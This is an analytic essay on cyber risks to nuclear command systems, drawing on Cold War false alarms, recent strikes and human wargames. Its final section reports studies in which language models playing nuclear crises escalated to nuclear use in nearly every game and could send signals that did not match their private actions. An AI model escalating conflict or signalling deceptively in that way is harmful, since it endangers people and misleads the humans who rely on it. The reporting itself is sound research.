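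Other American activity gave the Soviet Union grounds for suspicion. A CIA historical study (1997) described American-led naval and air operations near the Soviet Union in the early 1980s that used sophisticated concealment and deception to defeat Soviet early warning. Soviet officials who noticed gaps in their warning could not easily have told whether the Americans were practising for war or applying pressure.

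The Soviet Union tried to overcome its ignorance by collecting more information. In May 1981 the KGB started Project RYaN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The project arose from a broad fear of American intentions, not from CANOPY WING alone. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German files to show how it worked. The KGB compiled a list of 292 warning signs, including activity around the White House car park. Early instructions told agents to check blood bank supplies and watch the people who would make nuclear decisions.

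RYaN could increase the fear it was meant to test. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that agents abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, notes that the KGB and its East German partner, the Stasi, wanted agents with access to American decisions about war but apparently had none. They watched for visible signs instead, some of which, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, came from their own idea of how a country prepares for war.

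In August 1984 the KGB's deputy director for foreign intelligence, Lev Shapkin, warned the East German spy chief Markus Wolf that they must not be deceived by faulty indicators. Wolf wrote that analysts should keep checking whether a development was really a crisis. Wolf's officers considered the work a burdensome waste of time.

Soviet leaders were afraid, but they were not certain that an attack was coming. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, privately told the Stasi's chief that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and added that he might be wrong. Two years later the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that he did not think the United States would dare use nuclear missiles without enough reason. The Soviet government expanded RYaN and built a backup system so that it could retaliate, but it did not attack. Schaefer thinks the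 anxiety may have helped lead the Soviet Union towards disarmament later.

Such fear can still be dangerous. Andropov could not show that Soviet command would survive an American attack, and he stayed calm because of his view of American intentions. A leader who thought worse of the Americans could have read the same reports and reached a different conclusion.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

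On 9 November 1979, a training-tape error at NORAD made American warning screens show about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and the warning system sent the simulated attack out across the nuclear command network. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way.

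The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives a calmer account. Relations with the Soviet Union were not especially tense at the time, so some people doubted the warning from the start, and radar sites reported no attack to the warning centre. Both accounts could be accurate if the officers disagreed. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, later said that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency about them.

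Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the next alarms, which came in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that the United States checked for an attack in two ways. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The satellites and one type of coastal radar sent data directly to all four main command posts. NORAD, one of the four, also sent its own analysis to the other three, so their officers could compare it with the direct data.

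At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD said it had no sign of any launch. The duty controller nonetheless ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, so they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed Soviet land-based missiles. The Pentagon's command centre later received its own warning of submarine missiles.

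Officers decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the warnings did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce, and command posts were receiving conflicting information. The officer on duty at the Pentagon called a conference of senior officials, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off, as was usual for such a conference.

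The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, and only in the messages to some posts. NORAD staff could not see what their equipment was sending.

Officers dismissed the 3 June warning before engineers found the fault that caused it. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same arrangement to try to reproduce the error. The error recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, noted that the information was almost identical to that of 3 June.

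These checks worked because the fault produced implausible warnings that differed between posts, and because it did not affect the sensors. A skilled intruder could try to defeat both checks by sending every post the same believable sequence of launches, though matching the direct feeds from satellites and radars would be much harder. The chip fault also set off an alarm, which led officers to compare their screens, whereas an intruder who blocked a genuine warning would have given them no reason to do so.

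Hart and Goldwater praised the officers for rejecting the false data but observed "an air of confusion" afterwards, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. Someone planning an attack might cause a few false alarms beforehand, either to exhaust the crews or to teach them to ignore warnings.

The public record of what leaders did is fairly good. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that the situation was "very serious". Time magazine quotes his assurance that nobody would take irreversible action based on ambiguous computer information, although he expected the machines to produce misleading warnings again. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that he relied on "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. Its title refers to a call that woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew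 Brzezinski, with news of incoming missiles. The Archive linked the call to the 1979 alarm, but others have since questioned this, and the time of the call better fits the alarm of 3 June 1980.

NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added a display of what it was sending out and traced each message through the system. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare, under most conditions, the direct sensor data with NORAD's version before alerting crews. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, attributed wider weaknesses to poor management and unsuitable computers. The Air Force had begun replacing the computers in 1968 and did not expect the new ones to be ready until November 1981. In 1985 GAO officials said the faulty chip cost 46 cents and the repairs, including a new testing facility, cost more than $16 million.

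The investigators disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" come close to starting a nuclear war, while the GAO officials said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements are defensible, because starting bomber engines is much less serious than launching missiles, but the Soviet Union might have detected a larger alert and prepared its own forces.

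The frequency of lesser alerts supports the senators' confidence. In 1979 American officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. From the start of 1979 to the end of June 1980, only four cases reached the next level, a threat assessment conference. Officers had never called the highest-level conference, which brings in the president. They therefore had much practice at rejecting false alarms but none at handling a real attack.

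#### The reviews of American command

The false alarms came during a long series of warnings about the weakness of American command systems. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr 2012) describes several of these warnings, and Gartzke and Lindsay quote another from 1979.

| Year | Reviewer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | A Pentagon group that evaluated weapons systems | Command and control was "fragile" and highly vulnerable to a surprise nuclear attack |
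| 1970 | Blue Ribbon Defense Panel | A president might be unable to be sure of an attack until nuclear weapons had exploded |
| 1971 | The same Pentagon group | A small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable the worldwide command system |
| 1978 | Defense Science Board | A president in Washington could command the forces until killed, or try to escape, but could not do both |
| 1979 | A Strategic Air Command task group | Jamming, sabotage and electromagnetic pulse could stop warnings from reaching leaders |
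| 1981 | Pentagon review | The United States could not assure an effective first response to a nuclear attack |

Most of these reviewers were thinking about nuclear explosions, though the later findings include sabotage and jamming. An intruder might now exploit some of the same weak links. In response to the reviews, Carter increased the budget for command and communications by $1.3 billion, and Reagan's 1983 budget provided more than $14.7 billion for them. The share of missile launches that American satellites detected rose from about 60 per cent in 1978 to 96 per cent in 1980.

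Burr asks whether the reviewers exaggerated Soviet capabilities. They knew the American weaknesses in detail but had to guess at Soviet plans, and the American navy could have threatened the submarines that the Soviet Union would have used for a surprise attack. The Soviet government also worried about its own command system. Each side studied its own flaws closely and assumed its rival could exploit them.

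Analysts of hacking may well do the same today. A government that searches its networks with AI will probably find many flaws, and its officials may assume that a rival has found them too, usually with no way to check. In the 1970s this reasoning led mainly to spending and repairs, a fairly safe response if there is time for it.

### The fifty missiles and General Kehler's testimony

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for most of an hour with fifty Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based missile force. The Air Force found that a circuit card in an underground computer was not properly in place. Officials said aircraft could still have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it.

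Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, gave a more worrying account of the event in a 2017 newspaper article. He wrote that the crews could neither fire the missiles nor see whether someone else was trying to, and that for a while they could not rule out a hacker. By his account, President Obama then ordered a wider search for weaknesses, and investigators found that internet connections to the silos might have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems. Repairing those systems would have taken days or weeks.

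Both the loss of contact and its cause are well established. The evidence that the internet connections were dangerous comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Blair, and he did not claim that anyone had exploited them. A mechanical fault led to a search that apparently found a real cyber vulnerability, which suggests that suspicion can be useful even when it is wrong about the event that prompted it.

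Technicians could open the computer and look at the card because the missiles were on American soil and the country was at peace. If the same fault had occurred during a confrontation with Russia, US leaders would have had to decide within the hour whether to treat the loss of contact with fifty missiles as an accident.

In March 2013 the Senate Armed Services Committee questioned General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command, about cyberattacks. Kehler said he was very concerned about a possible attack on American nuclear command and on the weapons themselves, but did not believe they had a significant vulnerability. When Senator Bill Nelson asked whether Russia and China could prevent a cyberattack from launching one of their nuclear missiles, Kehler answered, "I don't know."

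Nelson was asking how well America's rivals protected their own weapons. A Russian missile launched by a hacker might hit the United States, however safe American systems were. Kehler commanded the American nuclear forces, so his admission suggests the American government lacked a confident answer.

His words are weaker evidence than they look. A general in a public hearing could hardly have said that the United States had found a flaw in Russian launch systems, because the Russians would have looked for it. He could not easily have said that the systems were secure either, if American hackers had learned this by getting inside. He would have given the same answer whether he didn't know or was keeping a secret, so a Russian officer could have learned almost nothing from it about American abilities.

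### Reported operations against North Korean missiles

In March 2017 *The New York Times* reported that Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to increase its cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, aiming to make test launches fail before they began or in their first seconds. Lindsay writes that the United States "may have conducted" such operations to manipulate data inside the missile systems. The American government never published an account of what it had done.

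North Korea had good reason to suspect sabotage, since seven of its eight tests of the Musudan, a medium-range missile, failed in 2016. But the failures could have happened without sabotage, because new rockets often fail and North Korea was testing this one in a hurry. To tell sabotage from bad engineering, an outsider would need the test data, which North Korea has not released. The same newspaper report acknowledged that other explanations were possible.

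If a missile of this type failed half the time without interference, seven or more failures in eight tests would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time, so bad luck would seem an unlikely explanation. If its natural failure rate were 80 per cent, seven or more failures would occur about half the time. Nobody outside North Korea knew the natural rate, so outsiders could not tell from the failures whether the operations worked.

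In 2017 North Korea tested other missiles, including two types that flew successfully and had the range to reach parts of the United States. If the United States was interfering, it at most delayed the programme. North Korea may also have learned to check its equipment more carefully, as Iran could after the discovery of Stuxnet.

These operations, if they happened as described, targeted peacetime tests, where a failed launch meant North Korea lost a missile and some time. The worry for deterrence is that the same methods might work on missiles meant for war. When a missile fails, North Korea's leaders can't tell whether the cause is a manufacturing problem their engineers can solve or an intruder who might make the whole force fail when they need it. Public reporting of the programme made the possibility of sabotage harder to ignore but didn't reveal where to look for it.

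Washington might also be misled if American officials believed that their hackers had caused the Musudan failures when the real cause was bad engines. They might then trust the same tools against an improved missile. According to the previous section, this kind of false confidence is the most likely to tempt a government to strike first. The public evidence does not show whether any official believed that hacking had caused the failures.

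### Ukrainian strikes on Russian radars and bombers

More recently, Ukraine openly attacked parts of the network that would warn Russia of a nuclear strike. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar site near Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite photographs showed damage to one of its buildings. A few days later, a drone flew towards another early-warning radar near Orsk, more than a thousand kilometres from Ukraine.

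*The Washington Post* reported that American officials had told Ukraine they were concerned that Russia might see the attacks on the radars as weakening its ability to deter the United States. The officials believed the radars had played no part in the war in Ukraine, but a Ukrainian official replied that Russia used them to track Ukrainian drones and missiles. Acton's account of entanglement would predict this disagreement, because Ukraine's conventional target was part of Russia's nuclear warning system.

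Russia could have cited its published 2020 policy to justify a nuclear threat. The policy allowed for possible nuclear use after attacks on important state or military sites, if the attacks would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. But Russia's leaders did not treat the damage at Armavir as meeting this condition. They could see what Ukraine had destroyed, and the radar faced south, away from the Arctic route that most American land-based missiles would take. Russia also had satellites and other radars.

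On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with more than a hundred small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia in lorries and launched close to several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about twenty were damaged, about ten of them beyond repair. Some of the aircraft were Tu-95s, which can carry nuclear weapons and had been firing conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had a strong conventional military reason to attack them.

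Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that the risk of escalation was rising because the attack had struck part of Russia's nuclear forces. Vladimir Putin told Trump by phone that Russia would have to respond, and Russia fired large numbers of missiles and drones at Ukraine over the following days. It did not use nuclear weapons, although it had widened its stated conditions for their use the previous November.

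Kroenig and Massa can reasonably cite both attacks as evidence for their argument. Russia lost part of its nuclear force and part of its warning system to conventional attacks, and its leaders responded with conventional weapons. But most Russian warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, so Russia never came close to losing its second strike. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons with which to exploit the damage.

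A cyberattack could make a calm reaction harder than these strikes did. Russian officers could count burnt aircraft on a runway, and Ukraine claimed the bomber attack within hours. If the officers found malware in a launch network, they would not know how many systems it had reached or who had put it there. If they suspected the United States, they would also have to consider whether a nuclear attack would follow. The Ukrainian cases are therefore good evidence that visible, limited damage need not cause panic, but they don't establish how a state would react to damage of unknown size.

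### How much so few cases can prove

Eight episodes in this history could conceivably have pushed a government towards nuclear use, if one counts CANOPY WING, the three false alarms, the loss of contact in Wyoming, the North Korean operations, and the Ukrainian attacks on radars and on bombers. None led to nuclear use. If they were eight independent trials of the same risk, this record would be compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a risk of up to about 31 per cent per episode. But they were neither independent nor alike. The alarm of 6 June 1980 repeated the one three days earlier, and the loss of contact in Wyoming came from a loose circuit card and involved no threat of war.

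The public record is also selective, which biases estimates in opposite directions. Governments may hide their worst scares, which would make the past look safer than it was. Many intrusions may also have gone unreported because they caused no alarm or ended in quiet repairs, which would make intrusions look more dangerous than they usually were. If the target never noticed a successful intrusion, its archives would hold no trace of it, and the attacker would have good reason to keep its own files closed.

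No recorded episode combined a real intrusion with an acute nuclear crisis. American officers could check the false alarms against other sensors, and Russia could see the Ukrainian attacks. The record also contains no example of the case Gartzke and Lindsay consider most dangerous, in which a government keeps making threats with a deterrent that someone has secretly disabled. That absence is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a crisis that ended peacefully might not have revealed it.

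The cases are more useful as evidence of how people behave with and without a second source of information. Officers in 1980 compared NORAD's messages with the sensors, and technicians in 2010 could inspect the faulty computer. During the years of RYaN, Soviet intelligence had no good second source, and it became more frightened as it collected hundreds of weak signs. Andropov and Gromyko still doubted that the Americans would attack, but that was a judgement about American intentions, which would be harder to hold during a war.

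## What have wargames found?

Because the historical record is so thin, researchers also study how people respond to invented nuclear crises. In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders or commanders, receive a scenario and decide what to do. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and contributed to a shift in US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. But a single game can't show which part of the scenario led to the exchange, or whether different players would have avoided it.

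Researchers have therefore started to run wargames as experiments. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) says that designers should assign players to conditions at random, repeat the same scenario many times, change one thing at a time, record what players do and avoid steering them. This requires a simpler and less realistic scenario. Schneider and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on hacking and nuclear weapons, testing whether cyber threats to NC3 lead to early nuclear use, caution or misplaced certainty.

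### The International Crisis Wargame

Schneider and colleagues ran their game twelve times over about two years, with 580 players in 115 teams. They held sessions at universities, the Naval War College and Sandia National Laboratories, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. Players ranged from students to a former head of state. About 71 per cent were American, 15 per cent described themselves as cyber experts and 16 per cent as nuclear experts.

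Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal forces, and both could deliver nuclear weapons in three ways. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, announces that it now rules the region and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The two scenarios took about three hours. After each scenario, the team wrote a response plan, choosing from sixteen actions and explaining its aims. Each player also filled in a survey alone.

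The designers randomly assigned each team an exploit against Other State's NC3, a vulnerability in its own, both, or neither. According to the handouts, an exploit would very probably work, but it was unclear how long a team would keep its access or how a vulnerable team could fix the flaw.

In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy and sanctions and used their armed forces defensively. A third put their nuclear forces on alert, but none used nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 85 per cent launched air attacks, 81 per cent ordered a nuclear alert, and 9 per cent, all of which had an exploit, used nuclear weapons.

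| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyberattack on rival's NC3, first scenario | Cyberattack on rival's NC3, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half the exploit-only rate | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | Over 30% of all teams without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | Over 30% of all teams without an exploit | 0% |

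The vulnerability mostly made teams careful. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had led to nuclear restraint. One player doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real". No team's plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons. These results count against the prediction that a government will strike first because it fears for its command system, and they fit the objection that such a government has reason to doubt that its own weapons would launch.

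However, many vulnerable teams responded in ways that could start a nuclear war by accident. They gave lower commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch. Some hoped this would also deter Other State by making it doubt that its exploit would work. One team without an exploit of its own planned to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

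The exploit made teams bolder. When Schneider and colleagues asked players why they had used it, the most common answer was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also saw it as less escalatory than bombing because it was covert and hard to trace. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned counterforce campaigns. Of these, 39 included a cyberattack on NC3 and four involved no hacking. Nineteen of the 39 combined the cyberattack with attacks by other means. One exploit-only team planned to attack NC3 first, destroy Other State's nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and then force a surrender.

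A minority of teams held the exploit back. Some were saving it for the second scenario, some feared nuclear retaliation, and one wanted Other State's command system to keep working to avoid unintended effects. In the first scenario, a vulnerability seems to have discouraged teams from using their own exploit, but this effect disappeared by the second.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the main danger comes from overconfidence in exploits, and that automation and predelegation are secondary. The first finding is more surprising because most earlier writing on hacking and nuclear weapons focused on fear.

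### What the teams knew

The game is weaker evidence about how states act when they don't know a rival's capabilities than its emphasis on uncertainty suggests. Vulnerable teams read that intelligence had reported that Other State had an exploit. The other teams read that their NC3 had no vulnerability, an assurance no real government could get. Players were unsure only how well an exploit would work and for how long, and the wording was nearly identical for the exploit and the vulnerability. The game therefore compared teams that had an exploit or a vulnerability with teams that did not. No team was told that intelligence could not determine whether the rival had an exploit.

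The vulnerable teams' restraint is therefore evidence about how governments behave when they know of a weakness they cannot repair. Gartzke and Lindsay predicted that such a government would either give in to coercion or feel pressure to use its weapons early, and the players' caution fits the first outcome much better than the second. A government that only suspects a weakness might be calmer, because the weakness may not exist, or more erratic, because it has nothing definite to respond to.

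The evidence for overconfidence also needs careful reading. Teams that expected their exploit to work were believing their handout, which gave the exploit a high probability of success. Better evidence comes from the vulnerable teams that planned to patch their flaw without knowing where it was or how to fix it. Some teams planned to use an exploit they didn't have, which is harder to interpret. Schneider and colleagues suggest that these players were already confident in hacking before the game. But every team received handouts on both exploits and vulnerabilities, so even teams with neither had read about access to a rival's nuclear command, and they may have got the idea from the handout.

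The exploit in the game was also a worst case. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider described real cyberattacks as much less dependable. Planners can prepare a bombing raid on a building in advance, but networks change constantly, and an attack that worked two hours ago may fail now. A leader whose advisers explained this might be less willing than the players were to build a counterforce campaign around an exploit.

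### What a live opponent might have changed

Each team wrote its plan without an opponent, and nobody worked out what would have happened next. Schneider and colleagues chose this design so they could compare teams directly. They note that many players still wrote conditional plans for what they would do if Other State acted first. But no team found out whether its exploit had worked, or saw Other State raise its alert level in response.

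Teams played without an opponent, so the game could not show how two plans that each looked reasonable might lead to war when combined. In the first scenario, one team with both an exploit and a vulnerability ordered some lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State so. Roughly a fifth of the teams in the same condition launched a cyberattack on Other State's NC3 in that scenario. If this team had faced one of them and the cyberattack had worked, its standing orders could have led to nuclear war, yet the game recorded no nuclear use in that scenario. The warning might have deterred the attack, but only if the other team had read it in time and believed it.

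Letchford and colleagues developed the game SIGNAL at Sandia and the University of California, Berkeley, to study whether certain new types of nuclear weapon make nuclear use more likely. Three players control rival countries on a map, trade, make alliances and fight. The game offers no direct evidence about hidden exploits, but thousands of people have played it, which shows that researchers can repeat a game with live opponents often enough to analyse the results statistically.

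### How firm are the numbers?

The nuclear results rest on very few teams. Each group had roughly 25 to 30 teams, so 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent is about three. All nine were in the two groups that had exploits. If exploits had no effect on nuclear use, that would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, which is good evidence that having an exploit mattered. The difference between six teams and three is much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly half the time. The game therefore doesn't establish that an exploit is more dangerous for a state that feels safe than for one that also feels vulnerable.

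The zeros are uncertain too. If none of 25 vulnerable teams used nuclear weapons, the true rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A one-in-ten chance that a frightened real government would strike first would be alarming. The difference in nuclear alerts in the first scenario is also uncertain, because a gap as large as the one between teams with and without exploits would arise by chance about one time in five.

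The much larger difference in behaviour between scenarios is more convincing. Among exploit-only teams, use of the exploit rose from 45 to 82 per cent as the crisis got worse, even though the exploit had not changed. But every team played the milder scenario first, so some may have saved the exploit for a second round they knew was coming. Leaders in a real crisis would not know whether they would get another chance to use it.

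People may also act more readily in a game than in office. League and Dawson (2026), who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias toward action. A player given an interesting card in a three-hour game will probably want to use it. This bias would make exploit use look more likely than it is, but it makes the rarity of nuclear use more impressive. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" by teammates for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal. League and Dawson add that, of the games they have reviewed that claim to be analytic, most lack adequate controls or statistics.

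The two countries were also equal in everything except hacking, so the game left out the highly unequal pairs that Gartzke and Lindsay considered most dangerous. Schneider and colleagues asked players how they would have acted against an unequal rival. In both scenarios, at least 40 per cent said they would have hacked more, whether the rival was stronger or weaker. These answers are guesses about their own behaviour, but they suggest that equality may have made the game safer than some real rivalries.

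### When a rival's AI was unknown

The think tank CSIS ran a smaller experiment in early 2023 that did vary what players knew. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally, Orange State, against a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided them between two rooms with almost identical briefings. In one room, the intelligence estimate described how far Purple State had built AI into its armed forces and government. In the other, players knew that Purple State used AI but not how or how much.

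Purple State followed a script that escalated the conflict in every round, whatever the players did. In the first round, each player chose three responses to a diplomatic crisis from a list of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military moves and economic pressure. In the second, Purple State damaged an Orange State airfield and naval base, and four Green State advisers died. In the third, Purple State attacked across the region with conventional weapons, hitting Green State's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

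The two rooms did not differ significantly on most measures. Players in both rooms combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, chose responses of similar average severity and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. In the third round, however, those who did not know about Purple State's AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional responses. They called this "escalating to de-escalate" and hoped that a stronger response would make up for what they didn't know. The other room chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple State a way out.

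There were hints of the same pattern in the first round. Players who knew about Purple State's AI chose the mildest kind of response ten times, against four times in the other room. They expected a capable AI system to notice a weak signal. Players who did not know preferred moderate pressure, to test how the rival reacted. About 60 per cent of their choices were at the third of six levels of severity, against 36 per cent in the other room. They also wanted more surveillance, partly to find out whether Purple State's systems might misread them, though some worried that this would look hostile.

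Of these games, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of ignorance itself, and it suggests that a state may use force partly to learn about its rival. But the evidence is weak. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the rooms. Even if ignorance made no difference, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one of six independent comparisons would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The experiment could also easily have missed real effects. With about fourteen players in each room, a difference of 40 percentage points in a yes-or-no choice would fail to reach significance about four times in ten. The experiment therefore gives little support to CSIS's broad claim that AI "does not pose risks on its own".

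The players were also uncertain about their rival's AI in general, including its use in intelligence, targeting and advice to leaders, and did not have to wonder whether Purple State had hacked Green State's nuclear command. Both states had a secure second strike, which removes the most important fear here, that of losing the ability to retaliate. Players who were told about their rival's AI also learned that the two sides were fairly evenly matched. Some of their calm may have come from that news, and a briefing that described a far superior rival might have had the opposite effect.

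More knowledge did not always reassure players. In the third round's discussions, players who knew about Purple State's AI worried more about a limited nuclear strike, although their numerical estimates of the risk did not differ significantly. Knowing that a rival relies on algorithms apparently led them to think harder about how those algorithms might fail.

### Automated defences and automated threats

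More recent games have mostly studied how people use AI, rather than how they respond when they don't know what a rival's AI can do. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) exercise brought together more than 60 officials, technical experts and campaigners to discuss how AI in nuclear command might affect deterrence over five years. Rautenbach points out that this was a structured discussion, not an experiment. It could show what experts worry about, but without comparison groups it couldn't measure how those worries would change their decisions.

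In the autumn of 2025, Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing one of the senior Chinese officers who advise the president. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the fleet's defences and fire on threats. It had been right 95 per cent of the time in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group turned it on but required a person to approve each shot. In the scenario, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. Every group kept a person in control, however dangerous the crisis became.

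Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame seem to have been less cautious and automated nuclear retaliation, perhaps because they had more to lose. Keating's colleagues could lose some ships by waiting for a person to decide, while the vulnerable teams feared losing their whole ability to retaliate. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the size of the possible loss. If it is right, governments are least reluctant to trust machines when they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

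*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a wargame in which people played against an AI model. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform with a naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO has to decide whether it is a commercial venture or a military move. The game covered about 24 hours of the crisis in five turns. The designers deliberately gave both the people and the AI incomplete information, which makes the crisis more realistic. But everyone played under the same uncertainty, so the game cannot show what difference the uncertainty made.

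A survey experiment comes closer to the problem of claims nobody can check. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people would control the launch, while others read that an automated system would launch if Russian sensors detected NATO forces intervening.

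Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. The politicians did not find the automated threat more believable on average, but their support for backing down was nine points higher when they faced it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have made the same best guess about the chance of nuclear use for both threats but felt less sure of it when a machine was involved. The wider range of possibilities may have led some of them to support backing down.

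If that is right, uncertainty can encourage caution even when it doesn't change anyone's best estimate. But the survey did not measure how sure the politicians were, so this remains a guess. The nine-point difference among politicians may also be partly due to chance. If about fifty of them read each version and answered yes or no, chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. The result for the public is much more reliable because the sample was about ten times as large.

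The survey also presented Russia's automation of its launch system as a fact, but a real government would have to decide whether to believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state would be very unlikely to prove such automation by sharing the source code, so the cyber commitment problem also applies. A state could therefore bluff, and the survey suggests that a bluff might help the state even if the other side only half believes it.

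### Language models as players

The most widely reported nuclear wargame of 2026 had no human players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other and against copies of themselves. Their makers have since replaced all three with stronger models. In each game, two models led nuclear superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models chose from about thirty actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

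On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could promise restraint and attack. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, to simulate a lost message or a disobedient officer. Only the model whose action was replaced knew about it, so its opponent had to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

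At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), and strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 per cent. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, though they sometimes reduced the violence. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75 per cent of those with one, because it escalated sharply when it faced defeat by a deadline. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a summary of the study, adds that a model's willingness to escalate often mattered more than its country's strength.

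This 95 per cent is not directly comparable with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the International Crisis Wargame, because the models had opponents, many turns and dozens of options, while the human teams wrote a single plan for each scenario. A fairer comparison comes from an earlier study, cited by Payne, that put people and models in the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts.

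Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data on models but little evidence of how people would behave. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mainly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat works only if the enemy believes it. The doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

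League and Dawson suggest a different cause. In their games, models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-running border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The goal may not explain the whole difference from Payne's results, because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the models make any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. Goals may also have mattered in the human games. The teams in the International Crisis Wargame wrote their own aims, and most wanted to return to the situation before the crisis. More of them might have escalated if the designers had ordered them to retake Gray Region.

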